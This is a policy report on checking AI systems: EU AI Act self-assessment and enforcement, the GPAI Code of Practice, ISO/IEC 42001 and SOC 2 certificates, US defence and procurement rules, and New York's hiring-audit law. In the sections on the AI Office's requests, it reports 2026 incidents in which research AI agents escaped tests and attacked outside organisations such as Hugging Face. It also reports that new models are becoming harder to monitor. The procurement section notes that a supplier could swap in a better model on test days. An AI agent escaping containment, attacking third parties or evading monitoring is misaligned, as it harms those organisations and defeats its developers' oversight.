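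The comparison isn't exact, because the agencies rated very large numbers of similar packages, whereas only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator could inspect every audit of them. But the rarity of disasters makes the problem worse for AI. Suppose a careless verifier certifies ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in any year. It has about a 60% chance of going five years without one. A careful verifier whose ten models each have a 0.1% chance has about a 95% chance. After five quiet years, buyers would have little basis for telling the two apart, and the careless one would probably have charged less.

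One remedy discussed for the rating agencies was to assign them to clients at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing. That seems too strong, because a regulator could assign verifiers by lottery and give a larger share of the work to those whose findings held up when inspectors repeated their tests. Verifiers would still compete, but on accuracy instead of on pleasing clients. The scheme would need inspectors who can repeat the tests and a fee that the developer cannot bargain down.

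Someone also has to act on accurate findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Miranda Bogen, who directs the centre's AI governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders when a model fails, and a duty to fix what the testers find. SB 813 could help with the standards, but neither it nor the Accord gives an auditor the power to delay a release.

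## The European Union: the developer declares first and regulators inspect later

Illinois will make every large developer hire an outside auditor each year. The European Union's AI Act relies more on companies to check themselves and declare the result before they start selling, and it lets public authorities inspect afterwards. The Act has separate tracks for high-risk AI systems, which are finished products with a sensitive use such as hiring, and for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, on which other companies build products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as lawmakers amended it in July 2026.

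### How a high-risk system reaches the market

A system is high-risk if it is used in one of the listed areas, which include employment, education, credit and policing. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs outside approval under EU product law. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for customers, human oversight, accuracy and security.

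*Conformity assessment* is the process of showing that a system meets those requirements. In most of the listed areas the provider does it alone:

1. It checks that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and changes its products, meets the Act's rules.
2. It compares the system's technical documentation with each requirement.
3. It confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.
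4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and keeps the paperwork for ten years.
5. It adds the CE mark, the same mark that appears on toys and phone chargers, and registers most systems in a database.

When a developer assesses its own system, the CE mark means only that the developer has declared the system compliant, although buyers could easily mistake it for outside certification. An outside check must be done by a *notified body*, a certifier that a national authority has designated for the work.

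| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other listed areas, except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise, usually a notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever that product's own law requires. If that law lets makers who follow standards assess themselves, the standards must also cover all the AI requirements |

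A notified body reads the documentation, examines the training and test data, and can run its own tests. Its certificate lasts up to four years for systems in the listed areas and up to five for products, and the body must reassess the system before renewing the certificate. A self-assessed system has no certificate. Its provider must keep the declaration up to date but does not have to repeat the assessment by any fixed date.

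A *substantial modification* does require a new assessment. This is a change made after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, its provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and those don't count as substantial modifications. This test of which changes matter is more flexible than Naver's sixfold rule, but the provider is the first to apply it.

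After sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The Commission, the EU's executive, has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Such incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination.

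### One hiring system from declaration to inspection

Suppose a Dutch company buys access to another developer's language model and builds software that ranks job applicants. A recruiter reads every application before rejecting anyone. The company tests the software on 10,000 past applications, half from men and half from women, and finds that it shortlists 31% of the men and 29% of the women. It documents a plan to retrain the software every month and to hold back any version in which that gap exceeds three percentage points. In January 2028 it signs the declaration and starts selling the software, which no outsider has examined.

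The monthly retraining needs no new assessment because the company planned for it. In October the company adds a setting that automatically rejects the lower-ranked half of applicants. This is a substantial modification because the company relied on the recruiter's review to meet the human oversight requirement, and software that only ranked applicants now rejects some of them. The company should assess the system again before releasing the update, but it treats the setting as a minor feature.

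In June 2029 a rejected applicant complains to the national authority. The authority can demand the documentation and data and, if those aren't enough, the source code. It sees that the declaration is older than the new setting. It then reruns the company's test and finds the software rejects 45% of men and 55% of women. The January test missed this gap because it measured only who reached the shortlist.

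The authority can order the company to fix or withdraw the product within 15 working days, and the company faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act requires the company and the employers to keep logs for only six months. The records of people rejected in October and November may already be gone, so the inspection can protect later applicants but may not identify everyone rejected earlier.

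If OpenAI sold the same tool on top of its own model, the Commission's AI Office would handle the case instead, because it supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Since the 2026 amendments, the office has been able to enter these providers' premises in the EU, copy their records and question their staff.

### Later dates and missing standards

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed areas and a year later for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, which include employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement mainly to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national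 authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity.

The missing documents are *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Without them, the Dutch company could still assess itself, but it would have to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means. A maker of facial recognition would have to use a notified body, because it would have no standard to apply. A delay in writing standards therefore increases demand for outside assessors, who are in short supply.

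To ease the shortage, the amendments let notified bodies that already work under certain product laws assess AI in the products those laws cover, provided the bodies meet some of the AI Act's conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by late January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date may also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. If the Dutch company had made its first sale in November 2027, it would generally not have needed an assessment until the October 2028 update. This rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as insignificant.

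### General-purpose models: a year of duties before enforcement

On the other track, duties began on 2 August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks as examples. The Act presumes that a model is in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois.

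*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines. Instead, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed it with them in "technical compliance dialogues". In 2025 the Commission also promised to treat signatories of its Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) says that dialogue remains the first choice and that the AI Office may use the powers where dialogue is not enough. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

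This puts staged verification into law. Regulators at first relied mostly on what companies chose to tell them, and a year later gained the means to check whether it was true. The delay gave the AI Office time to hire and learn, and gave companies time to correct mistakes without a penalty. However, the law sets a date from which the Commission may check claims but no deadline for checking any model, so a claim accepted in the first stage could remain unchecked indefinitely.

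### What signatories promise to report

Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

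A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a Model Report. The report describes the model, the risk tests and the safeguards, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It also explains why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The AAL proposal similarly calls for every certificate to state its conditions.

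| Event | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| It releases a model in the EU | Provide the Model Report by then, or a shorter interim report followed by the full one within 15 business days |
| It plans a change, such as new tools, that would materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk | Reassess the risk and update the report before releasing the change |
| An incident or new evidence undermines those reasons | Update the report within a reasonable time |
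| Six months pass, for its most capable models | Update the report, unless an exception applies, for example because the model has not changed |
| The model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | Send a first incident report within five days of learning of its involvement |

The AI Office does not approve releases, so its staff may still be reading a report when millions of people are already using the model. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

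The rule about planned changes would catch many cases that a fixed schedule misses. For example, OpenAI's "dots" put Astra into always-on agents less than four weeks after its release. The Code required a new assessment before the change if it weakened OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risk, but left that judgment to OpenAI.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market that meets the Code's conditions. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference that would increase the risk. A new flagship would rarely qualify, because developers build flagships to score higher.

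A company can also go without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to use while few evaluators exist. In both cases the company must justify its decision in the Model Report, so the AI Office can object, though perhaps only after release.

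The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. Apollo and SecureBio had far less time with Astra, so unless other outside evaluators had longer, the AI Office would have good reason to ask OpenAI about the time it allowed.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can obtain access through the API or by deeper means, including source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fine a provider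 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Unlike METR and Apollo, evaluators appointed by the Commission would not depend on the developer for access. However, the Act's rules for models do not let officials enter a company's offices, although its rules for the systems the AI Office supervises do. For models, the Commission therefore has to know what to ask for, and it relies on the threat of a fine to get honest answers.

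### The first requests

The AI Office used these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training-data summaries or taken part in the informal dialogues.

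The requests seem to be legally binding, as Mondaq describes them, though no court has ruled on this. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a false answer. The articles on general-purpose models, however, don't distinguish simple requests from others, and they allow a fine for failing to comply with a request.

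On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026, in Portuguese). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies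 had changed their practices. The office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. When that happens, a duty to report can't help until somebody notices the problem.

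The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not announced a model evaluation or a fine under these powers by then.

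### Whether the Act covers a test that escapes

Any case over the summer's incidents faces a legal obstacle because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of the research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. If the exemption covers them, the Commission might have a case only about the few agents that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

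There is also a good argument that the Act covers development. It tells providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would have little point if development were always exempt. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Still, it is unclear whether these duties ever apply to a model that nobody intends to sell, and lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

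### What following a standard or the Code proves

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a *presumption of conformity* once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then treat the system as meeting the requirements that the standard covers, unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Inspectors can still check whether the provider followed the standard. A certificate under another standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, does not create this presumption by itself.

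The Code has less legal weight. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but under the amending law, codes of practice grant no presumption of conformity. A signatory that keeps every commitment has strong evidence in its favour, but the Commission can still find that it broke the Act. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that hasn't signed must show compliance by other adequate means and will probably face more questions from the AI Office.

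Suppose a future standard required a hiring system to shortlist men and women at rates within three points of each other. The Dutch company's January test results would meet that requirement, and an inspector would start by presuming that the system complied with it. But the standard would not cover automatic rejection, where the gap was ten points.

### The dispute over self-assessment

In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties on AI developers depend on the developers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they want the EU to be able to verify those claims itself, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

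That would take specialists. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendments entitle the AI Office to adequate resources but set no figure. If inspections are rare, a careless company may reasonably expect never to face one.

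Self-assessment is a particular problem for hiring software. The buyer of a faulty toaster can see that it doesn't work, but a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pattern across thousands of others. Few applicants will have grounds for a complaint, so an authority that waits for complaints will miss most cases. Random inspections would find more.

The Act defends self-assessment mainly on practical grounds. Its preamble says that certifiers have limited experience with AI outside traditional product safety, so third-party assessment should stay narrow at least at first. Companies also know their systems best and update them often. If every substantial modification had to wait for approval from one of a few notified bodies, a company might postpone a fix that made its product fairer.

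Approval by an outside body can also fail. For years the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, although a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. PIP hid the evidence before scheduled visits, and French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A notified body that announces its visits and depends on the manufacturer's honesty may add little assurance beyond the manufacturer's own self-assessment.

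Self-assessment is therefore defensible where mistakes are reversible and an authority regularly inspects a sample without warning. It is much weaker for the most advanced models, whose failures could be large and permanent. The Code's outside evaluations partly address this, but they are voluntary, and the developer both arranges them and makes the first decision on whether it may skip them. The Commission could test that decision by having its own experts evaluate a model whose developer had claimed an exception.

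## Certificates and government purchasing

Unlike a European inspector, who can demand a company's data and source code, a buyer usually has to decide from whatever the supplier provides, often a certificate. The buyer then needs to know what the certifier examined, when, and whether the result covers the product on offer.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and chooses measures to deal with them. The standard lists 38 such measures, called controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. It must also audit itself regularly and correct what goes wrong.

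A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, whose initial audit has two stages. In the first, auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what the documents describe. The company must fix any serious failure before it gets the certificate. The certifier then returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit and must complete a full renewal audit before the certificate expires after three years.

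None of these audits has to include a test of a model. The standard requires a company to decide how it will test its systems and which results it will accept, but sets no maximum error rate. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that answer medical questions. One releases a new version only if doctors find a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, and the other accepts 1 in 100. An auditor might question the second threshold, but both companies could hold valid certificates.

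The certificate is still of some use to a buyer. A certified company should have a named person responsible for each risk and a record of which tests it ran on which version, so the buyer can ask for the names and the record.

An ISO certificate has an expiry date, but unlike the findings in the AAL proposal, it can remain valid when the company changes its model. A certified company must tell its certifier about major changes to its organisation or management system, but a new model developed under the old procedures may not count as such a change.

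### Reading Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025 and described it as "independent validation" of its framework for managing AI risks. The announcement answers some of a buyer's questions:

| Item | In the announcement | What the buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Schellman Compliance | Whether it is still accredited for this standard |
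| Accreditation | ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US body | Whether the certificate carries ANAB's mark |
| Dates | Announced on 13 January 2025 | Issue and expiry dates |
| Scope | None | Which products, sites and activities the auditors covered |

Anthropic says the certificate is in its online Trust Center, and certifiers' rules require every certificate to state its scope and expiry date. A buyer who relies on other pages could get the dates wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an entry created or renewed on 21 October 2025 but gives no certifier, scope or expiry date. On the usual three-year cycle, Schellman has to renew the certificate by about January 2028. A buyer who counted three years from the registry date would trust it for about nine months too long.

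The certificate's scope matters most, because a company can have one part of its business certified and leave out another. Anthropic's support site lists the certificate on a page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and sends users of consumer versions to a different page. A public office whose staff use personal Claude accounts therefore shouldn't assume the certificate covers those accounts. The certificate also doesn't cover other companies that build products on Claude, although their sales staff may show it to customers.

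The certificate also predates Claude Opus 5.5 by about 20 months. Anthropic had held it for more than a year when its agents attacked outside organisations in 2026. The EU's AI Office later asked about these incidents. The incidents don't show that Schellman made a mistake, because a company can have orderly procedures for managing risk and still set up a test badly.

### Who checks the certifier

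In place of a single licensing authority, certifiers of AI management belong to a chain in which each organisation checks the one below it:

| Who is under examination | Examiner | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Certifier, such as Schellman | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Certifier | National accreditation body, such as ANAB | ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006 for AI management |
| Accreditation body | Accreditation bodies from other countries | ISO/IEC 17011 |

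ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how certifiers calculate audit time. It was published six months after Anthropic announced its certificate, so ANAB could not have used the final text when it first accredited Schellman. A buyer can ask whether ANAB has since assessed Schellman against it.

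Sensiba, another certifier, says ANAB examined its policies, procedures and performance before accrediting it. An accreditation body checks how a certifier works and may watch some of its audits, but it doesn't audit every client again.

The arrangement in the last row of the table makes certificates usable abroad. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another and, if satisfied, agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Each body joins for particular kinds of certification, so a buyer should check that its membership covers AI management. In March, BSI (2026), a British certifier, added ANAB's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to those it already had from the British and Dutch bodies. One accreditation would have been enough if every buyer relied on mutual recognition, so some customers apparently still prefer an accreditation body they know.

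The chain has several weak points. A certifier can sell certificates without accreditation, and a buyer who sees "ISO" on the page may not notice. The AI company also chooses and pays its certifier. Each examiner sees only a sample, so if a company fakes its records and the certifier believes them, the accreditation body will see nothing wrong in the file.

### SOC 2: one date or several months

Many suppliers also offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the controls that protect customers' data. The report always covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the company had suitable controls in place on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

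Suppose a company requires two engineers to approve every change to the software that handles customer data. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor confirms that the rule exists and that the release system enforces it, but the company could have turned on enforcement only the day before. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor might sample 25 of the 140 changes made in that period and find three with only one approval. The report would list the test and the three exceptions, so the buyer could ask about them, whereas an ISO certificate would not include this detail.

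Even a Type 2 report starts to go out of date when the period it covers ends. Suppliers often cover the gap with a "bridge letter", in which they state that nothing important has changed since then, but no auditor has checked this claim.

Anthropic lists both types for its commercial products. Both are useful evidence about how it handles a customer's files, but weak evidence about how Claude behaves. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which created SOC 2, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from such systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), but it is too new to have a track record.

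### Reports that were worth little

In March 2026 the anonymous writer deepdelver, in *Delve* (2026), accused the start-up Delve of faking compliance for its customers. Delve sells software that collects evidence for SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, and it told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers. The writer alleges that Delve produced false evidence and drafted the auditors' conclusions, and that the audit firms signed them without proper checks. Delve denies this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve replied that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was only standard templates. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

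Financial auditing provides firmer evidence. In May 2024 the SEC found that the accounting firm BF Borgers had failed to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings. Staff had copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million, and the SEC barred both from auditing listed companies. BF Borgers was registered with the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, yet the false reports continued for more than two years.

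Firms that write SOC 2 reports get lighter supervision. American states license them and generally rely on peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their work. Delaware requires a review every three years, according to its Division of Professional Regulation's *Peer Review Program Information*. NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, notes that boards differ in how closely they monitor the results. Lema AI, which sells tools for checking suppliers, points out that a new firm can issue reports before its first review. CertPro, a compliance company, reports that the AICPA planned closer oversight of peer reviews of SOC 2 work from June 2026.

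A buyer can catch some problems by reading the audit report. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests checking whether it covers the service the buyer will use, how old the test period is, what has changed since and who did the audit. It also recommends asking why when dozens of companies all report zero incidents. An auditor who tested real controls at that many companies would almost certainly have found a few exceptions.

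### CMMC: staged checks in defence purchasing

A government that buys from thousands of suppliers can't read every report this closely. The US defence department, now also called the Department of War, designed its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check suppliers in stages. CMMC covers how contractors protect government information, not AI safety, so a contractor could pass while selling an AI system that behaves badly. But it shows how a buyer can accept a claim first and verify it later.

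Contractors at Level 1 handle ordinary contract information and must meet 15 security requirements. Level 2 is for sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical drawings, and has 110 requirements. Level 3 adds 24 more, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The department planned to introduce the checks over three years:

| Planned start | New check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | Contractors assess themselves at Levels 1 and 2 | Began as planned |
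| 10 November 2026 | Outside assessors certify many Level 2 contractors | Suspended |
| 10 November 2027 | Government assessors check Level 3 contractors | Suspended |
| November 2028 | The rules apply to all relevant contracts | Suspended |

The second phase would have changed the scheme most. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) cites the department's estimate that 35% of its contractors would need an outside Level 2 assessment and only 2% could reach that level by assessing themselves.

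A contractor can win work before it meets every Level 2 requirement. Suppose it assesses itself on 1 March and scores 95 out of 110. The minimum is 88, and nearly all of the missing points must come from the least serious requirements. The contractor gets *conditional* status and has 180 days, until 28 August, to close the gaps and assess itself again. If it misses the deadline, the conditional status expires. If it succeeds, its final status lasts three years from 1 March, not from the second assessment. A senior official must also affirm every year that the company still complies, and the Department of War says the assessment lapses otherwise.

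Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus fines. The Act already applied to defence contractors' cybersecurity scores before CMMC began. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a self-assessed score of 104 out of 110. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, on a scale that runs down to −203. The company corrected the figure only in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

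### Why the second phase did not begin

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the outside assessments, arguing that CMMC's costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Contracting officers were told in a memo of 3 September to remove the requirement for outside assessments. The pause was still in force at a congressional hearing on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, so the phase planned for 10 November did not start.

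At that hearing, the head of a five-person company said that preparing for Level 2, paying an assessor and fixing any problems would cost just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee. The suspension removes only part of this heavy burden. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* stresses that contractors must still meet the same security requirements, so the company would save the assessor's fee but still have to pay for good security. The witness wanted the government to mark sensitive information more clearly, so that fewer companies would need Level 2.

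The department now relies on self-assessments and some government inspections. The Cyber AB, which authorises the outside assessors, argues that self-assessment has already failed in the defence industry. It has an obvious interest in bringing outside assessors back, though MORSECORP's score supports its point. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* says that relying mainly on a contractor's own statement, with no outside assessor, may increase the contractor's legal risk if that statement is wrong.

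Some buyers have kept the stricter rule voluntarily. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, in which only 23.3% of main contractors said they were relaxing the second-phase requirements for their subcontractors.

The department has received more than 1,100 responses to its review. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the scheme to depend less on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department is also asking about "optimizing self-attestation capabilities", as the SBA Office of Advocacy notes. By late October the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

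The department is still open to outside checks. In September it ordered staff to accept certification by independent accounting firms in place of some of its own reviews of contractors' business systems, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*. It seems to object to the cost of special government requirements.

### What governments ask of AI suppliers

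US agencies outside national security follow memos on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Canadian government has had rules for automated decisions since 2019.

| Rules | Before award or launch | During use |
|---|---|---|
| OMB, April 2025, all AI purchases | The agency says in its call for bids whether the use is likely to be high-impact, and tests proposed systems where practical | The contract lets the agency test and monitor the system. The supplier gives notice before adding new AI features |
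| OMB, December 2025, large language models | The supplier provides a usage policy, a model or system card, user guidance and a way to report bad outputs | The model must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral |
| Canada, automated decisions | The department publishes an impact assessment and tests for bias. Experts review systems with larger effects | The department monitors results, updates the assessment after changes and keeps the right to test proprietary software |

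The OMB memos call for more disclosure than proof from suppliers. Most large developers already publish a usage policy and a system card, so providing these documents takes little extra work. Neither memo requires outside verification of the documents or makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a condition of award. The neutrality rule has a stronger sanction, because under the executive order behind it, a supplier that breaks its contract and fails to fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model. But the government has no agreed measure of neutrality, so a supplier could reasonably dispute a finding against it.

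For high-impact uses, such as decisions about benefits, a separate OMB memo requires the agency to test the system in advance, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. The agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these conditions. These requirements give the agency a reason to demand good evidence from the supplier, because the agency will be responsible if the system fails.

Canada's rules also place most duties on the department that uses the system. Their most useful provision for a buyer lets the government have outsiders audit a supplier's proprietary software. A department that forgot to include this audit right in the contract would have to negotiate for it later, probably after something had gone wrong.

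### A contract schedule

Suppose a state agency wants software that reads benefit claims and drafts decision letters for $100,000 a month. A supplier has built one on another company's language model. It holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and claims that at least 97% of its letters state the claimant's entitlement correctly. The contract could include these terms:

| Moment | Term |
|---|---|
| Bid | The supplier provides the full certificate, its latest SOC 2 Type 2 report, the model version and the test results behind the 97% claim |
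| Acceptance | The software drafts letters for 500 past cases that the supplier has never seen. It passes with no more than 15 errors |
| Material change | The supplier gives 20 business days' notice before changing the model, its instructions, filters or tools, and keeps the old version available for 90 days. It reports a suspended certificate within two days |
| Retest | The agency may repeat the test after any such change or serious error, and once every three months without giving a reason |
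| Remedy | After a failed test, the supplier restores the last version that passed and has 30 days and one further attempt to fix the new one. If it fails, the agency may leave and recover the cost of a replacement |

The bid documents help the agency reject weak suppliers with little effort, but the acceptance test is its only direct evidence for the 97% claim. With 500 cases, software that gets 2% of letters wrong would pass about 95% of the time, and software that gets 5% wrong would pass only about 2% of the time. Software with a true error rate of exactly 3% would fail more than 40% of the time, so a supplier should promise slightly lower accuracy than it expects to deliver.

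The software makes nine errors and goes live in April. In September the supplier gives notice that the developer will soon retire the underlying model. The agency tests the replacement on 500 new cases and finds 27 errors, so it stays with the old version. It can do so only because the contract required the supplier to secure 90 days of access. Without that requirement, the agency could not have used its right to return to the old model, because the model would no longer have existed.

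Three weeks later the supplier returns with better instructions for the new model, which makes 11 errors in another 500 cases. The supplier gets only one retry, because with unlimited attempts it would eventually pass by luck. The cases must also be new each time, or the supplier could adjust the software to fit the old ones.

Each full test also takes the agency about 167 hours of staff time if two caseworkers each spend ten minutes on every letter. For the routine checks every three months, the agency could read 100 letters and run the full test only if it finds more than five errors. The agency should choose the date and pick letters that the software has already sent to claimants, since a supplier that knows when a test is coming could switch to a better model for that day. The contract should also count a supplier's refusal to be retested as a failed test.

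## Two audit rules whose results were measured: hiring software in New York City and factories in Gujarat

Researchers have measured the results of two government rules that require audits. New York City requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias before they use it, but employers published few audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year. Most factories submitted audits, but many of the reports were false until an experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors.

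### What New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), testified that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within one year of its use. The employer hires an independent auditor, posts a summary of the results on its website and tells candidates about the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a violation can cost up to $1,500 a day.

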